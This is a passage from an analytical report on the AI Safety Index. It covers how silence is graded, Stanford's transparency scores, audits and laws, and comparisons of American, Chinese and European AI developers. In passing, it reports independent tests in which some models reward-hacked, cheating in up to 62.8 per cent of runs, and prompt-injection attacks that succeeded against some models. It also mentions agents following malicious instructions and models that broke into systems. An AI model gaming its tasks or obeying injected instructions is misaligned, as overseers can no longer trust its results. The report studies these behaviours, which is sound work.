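One way to measure the effect of silence is to replace a company's F grades with the best grade that any company received. The result is the company's score if its undisclosed practices matched the best in the Index. The best grade in Risk Assessment is a C+ (2.3) and the best in Governance and Accountability is a B (3.0). For Z.ai:

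*0.88 + (2.3 + 3.0) ÷ 6 = 0.88 + 0.88 = 1.76*

That would put Z.ai above Meta (1.32) but below Google DeepMind (2.01). The same substitution adds 0.88 to the scores of DeepSeek and Mistral. The last column of the table shows how many grade points each company would have to gain across the two domains to match Meta. No company can gain more than 5.3.

| Company | Published score | Highest score with C+ and B | Grade points needed to reach Meta's 1.32 |
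|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 1.76 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 1.35 | 5.1 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 1.21 | 5.9 |

Z.ai could reach Meta's score with roughly Meta's grades in these two domains, since two D+ grades are worth 2.6 points. DeepSeek would need to match the best companies almost exactly, and Mistral can't catch up this way.

These figures are approximate because the letter grades don't show exact scores. An F may stand for a domain score of almost 0.7, which would make the gain smaller, and the best companies' exact scores may be slightly higher than a C+ and a B. Allowing for both, Z.ai's adjusted score would be between about 1.5 and 1.9, still between Meta and Google DeepMind. DeepSeek's would be about 1.1 to 1.5, so its position relative to Meta is uncertain. Mistral's would be about 1.0 to 1.3, so it would match Meta only at the top of its range.

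The top three keep their places, but Meta's fourth place is not secure, and the order below it is even less certain. DeepSeek and Mistral could both pass Alibaba Cloud and xAI, and neither would then fail overall. Alibaba's entries for dangerous-capability evaluations are as blank as DeepSeek's, and a C+ for Risk Assessment alone would raise Alibaba's overall score from 0.87 to about 1.25. Mistral could also move out of last place, although it came last on all four sets of safety benchmarks, which don't depend on what it discloses.

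These ceilings rest on the generous assumption that a company tests its models as well as OpenAI does and protects whistleblowers as well as Anthropic does, without disclosing either. It is more realistic to use the grades from the Future of Life Institute's winter edition, which gave Z.ai a D+ for risk assessment and a D for governance. Restoring those grades would give Z.ai about 1.26, just below Meta. DeepSeek had a D in both domains, and restoring those grades would raise it to about 0.80, a D-.

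Z.ai's fourth place also depends on treating its governance as unknown, which is hard to justify because Z.ai answered the survey. If its Risk Assessment grade alone rises to a C+, Z.ai again scores about 1.26. So Meta probably belongs ahead of Z.ai, but the evidence is much weaker than the gap between a D+ and a D- suggests.

Safety Frameworks is different because the domain covers published frameworks, so the lack of one is itself evidence about the company. If a rater treated unpublished frameworks as unknown too, and gave each company Anthropic's B-, Mistral would reach about 1.66, DeepSeek 1.80 and Z.ai 2.10, which would put Z.ai ahead of Google DeepMind. Mistral has the best case for this treatment because the European Code of Practice lets a company send its framework to the regulator without publishing it in full, but customers and researchers still can't use a framework they haven't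 seen.

### A direct measure of disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids the problem by rating disclosure itself, so zero is the correct score when a company publishes nothing on an indicator. The latest edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025) from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. The indicators cover the whole life of a model, from training data to its use after release, so most are not about safety testing.

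| Company | Home country | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | United States | 95 |
| Average of all 13 | | 41 |
| DeepSeek | China | 32 |
| Alibaba | China | 26 |
| Mistral | France | 18 |
| Midjourney | United States | 14 |
| xAI | United States | 14 |

Mistral's score comes from a secondary source, Aigazine's *IBM Hits 95 on AI Transparency Index While Industry Average Drops*. Mistral is the only European company among the 13 scored, so its score is weak evidence about European developers in general. Z.ai is not among the 13.

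The nine American companies score higher on average than the other four, mainly because they disclose more about how people use their models, what effects the models have after release, and how the companies can be held to account. But the two lowest scorers are also American. As a group, the five developers that release open-weight models score higher than the eight that don't in every part of the index, though three of the five (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) are in the bottom half. Publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal what data the company trained it on or how the company tested it.

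The average score fell by 17 points from 2024, partly because Stanford made several indicators harder and added new ones. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 per cent.

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the researchers collected information by hand for six companies that did not submit a report, including Anthropic, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI, and then used an AI agent to find what they had missed. Anthropic lost fewer than ten points by not submitting a report. A company that documents its work publicly can therefore decline to submit one without losing many points, at least when the rater searches thoroughly. The paper discloses that Kevin Klyman joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores,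 and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

DeepSeek discloses more than twice as much as xAI on Stanford's indicators, yet xAI publishes the results of dangerous-capability tests and DeepSeek doesn't. General secrecy can't explain this gap, because DeepSeek is evidently willing to publish technical information. It may have little testing to report, or it may consider the results too sensitive to publish in China.

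### Whether to penalise silence

The main reason to penalise silence is that companies would otherwise exploit it. If a rater gave silent companies the industry's average grade, companies with below-average practices would get a better grade by publishing nothing. The silent group would then consist mostly of poor performers, so an average grade would be too generous. If the rater lowered the grade to match, the better companies in the group would gain by publishing, and the remaining group would be worse still. A low grade for silence is therefore a reasonable estimate of a company's practices as well as a penalty, provided that companies can publish easily and know that raters are watching.

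Marking companies down for missing information also puts the burden of proof on them, because they know what they tested and can release the evidence, whereas raters can't search their files.

The argument wrongly assumes that disclosure is about equally burdensome for every company. Chinese companies report to regulators, while large American developers have to publish by law, so an American company's openness is weaker evidence of its attitude. Publishing can also increase risk, for example by showing attackers which safeguards failed, and the Seoul commitments let companies withhold details for that reason.

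An outsider may also miss what a company has published. Stanford's use of an AI agent to check its own searches suggests that this is a problem. It is probably worse for documents in Chinese, which few of the Index's reviewers are likely to be able to read.

Another objection is that a grade hides the reason for a low score. Readers may take DeepSeek's F to mean that it tests badly, when the evidence shows only that it reports nothing. The Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, but it could at least show how much evidence each grade is based on. For example, in the five areas of dangerous-capability testing, it could print "5 of 5" beside Anthropic's grade and "0 of 5" beside DeepSeek's. xAI would get "4 of 5" with a D-, making clear that its problem is the quality of its tests rather than a lack of information.

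Penalising silence too lightly discourages disclosure, because companies that disclose give critics material. For example, the Institute criticised OpenAI for the late timing of its external testing, using information that OpenAI itself had disclosed. The criticism is fair, but a company that had left the question blank would have avoided it. Unless a blank lowers a grade at least as much as a bad answer does, companies will learn to leave blanks. On balance, penalising silence is the better rule for safety ratings, as long as the rater tells readers which low grades are due to silence.

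### What new audits and reports will show

New laws could fill in some of the missing information, but probably mostly for the American companies, which already disclose the most and have test results in at least four of the five areas. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require large developers to issue a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. According to the Future of Life Institute, the report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. These requirements closely match several of the Index's indicators.

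Illinois's law, SB 315, also requires independent audits, which could show whether a company's published results are accurate. The Institute's reviewers found almost no independent review of safety evaluations at any company. How much raters learn from the audits will depend on how much of each one becomes public.

A voluntary White House accord has nearer deadlines. Six companies signed it in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI. The accord, which covers internal controls and audits, is one page long according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Officials met the signatories on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor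 to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

The auditors will examine whether each company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. They will report to the board committee, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. The accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass audits of very different strictness. By January raters may know who the auditors are, which would be useful for the Index's indicator on independent review, but they may not learn what the auditors found. An auditor that a company chooses and pays also has the kind of financial tie that reviewers criticised in external testing.

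The US government may also require AI developers to report incidents. Its AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is considering the idea and has until about 1 February 2027 to make recommendations. Clayton cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A duty to report would reduce the disadvantage of companies that now disclose incidents voluntarily, but only if the government publishes the reports or at least the number from each company.

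None of the American measures seems likely to reveal much about DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. The EU's AI Act could, because it covers companies that offer their models in the EU wherever they are based. Under the Code of Practice, signatories whose models carry systemic risk must run evaluations that are at least state of the art, using methods that bring out a model's full abilities. The Code names human uplift studies as one example. Mistral has signed the Code, and the three Chinese companies have the same legal duties under the Act for any model that carries systemic risk.

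This is almost exactly the information missing from the Index's grading sheets, but companies give it to the European Commission's AI Office in confidence. The Office could still help raters, without publishing sensitive details, by announcing which companies had submitted a safety framework and a report on each model. Raters could then distinguish companies that had given this information to their regulator from those that had not given it to anyone.

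## From company grades to a comparison of countries

The AI Safety Index rates companies, but readers can easily take its results as a ranking of countries. The five American companies average 1.78, the three Chinese companies average 0.74, and Mistral, the only European company, scores 0.33. Even if every company disclosed everything, these averages would show that American developers are safer only if the nine companies were typical of their countries and the scores reflected how much danger each company's models pose.

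### How stable the averages are

Among the American companies, Anthropic scored 2.01 points higher than xAI, almost twice the 1.04-point gap between the American and Chinese averages. The American company scored higher in 13 of the 15 possible pairings of an American company with a Chinese one. The two exceptions are xAI's pairings with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

A gap this large would rarely arise by chance, since only three of the 56 ways to pick three of the eight American and Chinese companies give an average as low as 0.74. But the Future of Life Institute didn't choose the companies at random, so the gap is weak evidence about developers outside the Index.

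The table shows how the gap changes with the method.

| Calculation | American companies | Chinese companies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 1.78 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| Median | 2.01 | 0.87 | 1.14 |
| Average without each country's best company | 1.57 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Double weight for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 1.98 | 0.74 | 1.24 |
| Average without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
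| Winter 2025 edition, equal weights | 1.87 | 1.04 | 0.83 |

Without the three leaders, most of the gap disappears, and Meta accounts for what remains, since xAI is below the Chinese average. This suggests that American companies outside the top three have only slightly better practices than Chinese companies, though it would be unfair to compare the countries this way, because the calculation removes the best companies from only one of them. The pattern is the same in the Future of Life Institute's winter scores, where the American average without the top three was 1.14 and the Chinese average was 1.04.

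Giving more weight to the most capable developers widens the gap between the American and Chinese averages, because the three companies with the highest grades also build the strongest American models. No set of weights could raise the Chinese average above 0.88, the score of Z.ai, the highest-rated Chinese company. If the other four American companies shared the remaining weight equally, xAI would need about 84 per cent of the total to bring the American average down to 0.88.

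The gap also remains when any single domain is removed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives domain results only as letters, so the next table converts them back into numbers. The conversion makes the overall gap slightly too large (1.13 instead of 1.04).

| Domain | American average | Chinese average | Gap in this domain | Overall gap without this domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
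| Risk Assessment | 1.78 | 0.00 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| Current Harms | 1.48 | 1.37 | 0.11 | 1.33 |
| Safety Frameworks | 1.94 | 0.47 | 1.47 | 1.06 |
| Existential Safety | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 1.21 |
| Governance and Accountability | 1.60 | 0.23 | 1.37 | 1.08 |
| Information Sharing | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 1.09 |

xAI's place behind Z.ai and Alibaba is less secure. Without Current Harms, where xAI failed, the three companies would be so close that the exact scores behind the letters could put them in any order. Mistral would be level with DeepSeek.

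Current Harms is also the domain where the two countries are almost equal. The Institute says it covers "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". It had the smallest gap in the winter edition too, at 0.26. Publicity may have lowered American companies' scores here, but the benchmark results, which don't depend on publicity, are also close. The four American companies with results average 0.92 on Stanford's HELM Safety, and the Chinese companies average 0.86. The Chinese companies are slightly ahead on AIR-Bench, 0.86 to 0.83, and the two groups tie on TrustLLM. The American companies have a clear lead only on the Center for AI Safety's set, 45 to 57, where lower is better.

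American companies therefore have a large lead in documented safety practices but a small, inconsistent one in how their models behave on standard tests.

### Capability and danger

A company with better safeguards can still pose more danger if its model can do more harm. Suppose a hundred criminals each ask a model for help attacking ten company networks. The model from Northlight, an invented company, can break into eight of the ten, and its filter stops 95 of the hundred requests, so the criminals get into 5 × 8 = 40 networks. Southmere, also invented, has no filter, but its model can break into only one network in ten, so the criminals get into 100 × 1 = 100, and Northlight is safer. If Northlight's filter stopped only 80 requests, however, the criminals would get into 20 × 8 = 160 networks, and Northlight would be more dangerous than Southmere despite its better safeguards.

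How much this matters for the United States and China depends on how far ahead American models are, which people dispute. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months. Stanford's AI Index Report suggests that Chinese models have largely caught up in quality. Others object that good benchmark results don't show that China has solved its shortage of computing power. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, warned that Chinese companies may be keeping much better models private.

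*Red Lines*, by Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, compares test results for Chinese and American models. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests whether agents can solve software problems through a command line, Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 56.2 per cent, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and well behind Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 65 per cent. The gap in hacking was wider, as the Chinese models he examined needed human guidance for complex attacks, while GPT-5 could do some of a mid-level operator's work alone. That gap may since have narrowed, because by August Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was nearly as good at hacking as American models.

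Remler argues that the United States should judge Chinese models by what they can already do, since a model that can run a cyberattack is dangerous even if an American one is better. This reasoning is sound, but it applies equally to American models. If the American lead is large, much of today's danger comes from companies with a C or a C+. The four companies with the highest scores are also the four that have acknowledged break-ins by their models. If Chinese models catch up, the lack of published testing at DeepSeek and Alibaba will matter more than it does now.

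### Which companies stand for a country

The Index covers three of the seven Chinese developers that Remler's assessment identifies as leaders. It leaves out ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot and Tencent. (The summary of *Red Lines* lists Baidu in place of ByteDance.) The Index also leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. SaferAI scored their safety frameworks between 16 and 18 per cent, about the same as xAI's, so including them would probably lower the American average.

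Even so, the missing companies are unlikely to reverse the order. If Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all scored 0, the American average would fall to about 1.1. For China to match it, the four missing Chinese companies would have to average about 1.4, slightly above Meta's score. This is improbable because no major Chinese developer has published tests of a frontier text model that cover cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

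The size of the gap is much less certain. If the three American companies scored the same as xAI and the four Chinese companies matched the current Chinese average, the gap would shrink from 1.04 to 0.62.

Results from Gray Swan's tracker, which covers some of these companies, are another reason to distrust national averages. The tests measure prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that a model reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, and attackers succeeded against it 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attempts. An open-weight model from Nvidia did worst, at 94.3 per cent, iAfrica reported. Both companies are American, so a model's country would not have helped a buyer choose between them.

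Europe's average is the least reliable of the three because it comes from one company, Mistral. Mistral had a guaranteed place under the Institute's regional rule, whereas most of the American companies had to qualify by having strong models. Europe's average also depends on which companies count as European. If Google DeepMind counted as European because of its London headquarters, Europe's average would rise from 0.33 to 1.17, well above China's, and the American average would fall only to 1.73, without any company changing its practices. The Institute plans to add more regions and companies.

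### Whether agreement between ratings counts

Several ratings place Anthropic and OpenAI first, but this agreement is not strong confirmation because the raters did not work independently. The Institute relied on SaferAI's indicators and evidence for frameworks, and added its own findings to AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. AI Lab Watch probably found more research from the companies it followed than the Institute's staff would find in a single search, so those companies may have an advantage in the Institute's rating.

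American companies' lead in the Index does not come from these borrowings, though. The gap is 1.06 without the frameworks domain and 1.21 without Existential Safety, which contains the research indicator. SaferAI's own ratings can't be used to confirm the lead because they include no Chinese company.

Raters also depend on the same company documents, so every rater could credit a company for the same false claim. Such errors would favour companies that publish a lot, most of which are American.

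Stanford's transparency index is more independent, and it also gives American companies higher scores on average. But *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (Exame, 2026) points out that a secretive company can still make a good model.

The best check comes from organisations that test models themselves. Concordia AI's early monitoring results gave OpenAI's and Anthropic's models consistently low risk scores. In Gray Swan's tests of reward hacking, the two companies' models took the top seven places, according to iAfrica. Open-weight models from the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but so were Nvidia's. Two other American models, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 50.9 and 62.8 per cent of runs respectively. Independent tests therefore support a lead for OpenAI and Anthropic much more than for American developers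 in general.

### What people conclude about countries

Commentators, including Axios, have mostly used the Index's grades to argue about self-regulation. Tests of models have played a larger part than the grades in the debate over which countries should build frontier AI.

Remler uses such tests to argue that Chinese AI is a growing threat to American security. He writes that Chinese developers "systematically underinvest in guardrails" against cyber misuse. As evidence, he reports that DeepSeek's R1 refused harmful cyber requests at less than half the rate of GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.5, and that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

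This is good evidence about DeepSeek, but R1 came out in January 2025. The claim about Chinese developers as a group is hard to reconcile with the Index's newer results, in which Alibaba had the highest average on HELM Safety and Z.ai refused the largest share of harmful requests on AIR-Bench. Neither benchmark focuses on hacking, so Remler could still be right about cyber misuse. Open weights also strengthen his case, since users can remove a model's guardrails.

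Remler's cyber comparison also reuses ratings from one debate in another. He takes some of his figures from Concordia AI and uses them to show a threat from China, combining them with results from American companies' own reports and from the US government's testing institute. The testers gave the models different software tools and sometimes used different subsets of the tasks, so part of the measured gap may come from the test set-up.

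He wants the US Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of every advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release, arguing that Western research has focused too heavily on American developers. The assessments would help anyone deciding whether to use a Chinese model. To show which country's models are safer, the department would also have to publish results from the same tests on American models.

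The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) cautions against reading its grades as a verdict on China. It notes that the index scores companies on self-governance and information sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It adds that Chinese companies rely less on self-governance because China already regulates advanced AI, whereas the United States and Britain had at the time passed no such rules for frontier AI. California, New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws, so the contrast is no longer as sharp.

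According to the 2026 edition, American companies often make voluntary promises, while Chinese companies often face draft laws and government standards that are not yet in force. The Future of Life Institute says it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to follow the promises or the pending rules. China's recommended standards are nominally voluntary, but regulators use them to judge whether companies comply with binding rules, so a company that ignores one can end up breaking the law, whereas no regulator penalises a company for breaking its Seoul commitments.

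Some indicators seem to favour Western companies. Five of the ten in Information Sharing cover voluntary cooperation, including reporting to the G7 and signing the EU's Code of Practice, and China belongs to neither body. No indicator is devoted to the commitments that 17 Chinese companies made through their country's AI Industry Alliance. But with equal weights, going from an F to an A on all five would add only 0.33 to a company's score, less than a third of the gap between the countries. Without the three domains closest to self-governance (Safety Frameworks, Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing), the gap in letter grades is still 0.87.

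The Western slant of the indicators explains part of the low Chinese grades. The remaining gap comes mostly from Risk Assessment, and there is little evidence that Chinese regulators make up for what the companies don't publish. Remler says they don't because he considers China's AI rules an instrument of political control, which is too sweeping, since some Chinese state-backed institutions also test whether models would help someone make dangerous chemicals. But no binding national rule requires such a test. Singer and colleagues found in 2025 that China had engaged with other countries on frontier AI without imposing safety requirements that could make its own developers less competitive.

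Mistral objects to the comparison for another reason. It told Axios that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" is itself a risk, and that open models which outsiders can examine are a check on it. This is an argument for more developers in more countries. The Index can't settle it because none of its indicators measures the danger of a few companies controlling the technology.

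The Institute concludes in the 2026 edition that "inadequate safety is a global problem, not a regional one", pointing out that the three failing companies come from the United States, China and Europe. This argument is weak because the pattern depends on where the Institute sets the threshold for failing. With ordinary rounding, only Mistral would fail. If a company needed a D to pass, all three Chinese companies would fail but only one of the five American ones. No company failed in the winter edition, while both Chinese companies in the Index failed in July 2025.

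Other parts of the report support the conclusion better. No company scored above a C+, and reviewers found no credible plan for controlling highly advanced AI at any of them. Every country's developers can fall short even if the best American companies fall short by less.

### Company grades and government oversight

Company grades don't measure how well governments oversee AI. The EU has the most extensive binding rules for general-purpose models, yet Mistral, a French company, came last. The Institute calls this "European dissonance", but strict rules and a low grade can coexist because the AI Act requires Mistral to satisfy the AI Office, while the panel grades what Mistral shows the public.

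European rules also apply to foreign companies. Three of the four companies in the Index that signed the whole Code of Practice are American, and Exame reports that signatories tend to score slightly higher on Stanford's transparency index. The Code may have encouraged them to disclose more, or companies that already disclosed a lot may have been more willing to sign. If the Code did lead to more disclosure, the American companies' openness is partly a result of European policy.

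A government can also raise a company's grade by offering to test its models. OpenAI got credit for external testing partly because the American and British government institutes tested GPT-5.5. China had no exact equivalent of these institutes in 2025. Singer and colleagues found that some members of the China AI Safety and Development Association tested models, but that the quality of their tests was sometimes unclear. A Chinese company as willing as OpenAI to submit its models would therefore have found it harder to earn the same credit.

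The company grades don't measure a government's power to stop a release. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The orders came too late for this edition, but none of its 37 indicators would have covered them. Anthropic's B for Governance and Accountability reflects the company's legal structure and whistleblowing policy, so it isn't a measure of American oversight.

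American oversight still relies heavily on the companies' cooperation. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* describes the September agreement as effectively industry self-regulation, with promises that go little further than earlier ones. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. If they do, Meta and xAI may adopt some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's practices, and nationality would then be a better guide to a company's safety practices.

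A fair comparison of governments would need its own indicators, such as whether officials can test a model before release, whether they can stop it, and whether they have ever done so. The United States and China might both score poorly. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government yet has institutions that combine the technical ability to evaluate models with national security authority and diplomatic coordination. China's cyberspace authorities must approve a chatbot before a company can offer it to the public, but they mainly check for political and social risks. The US Commerce Department has halted an American model on security grounds, but only after the model's release.
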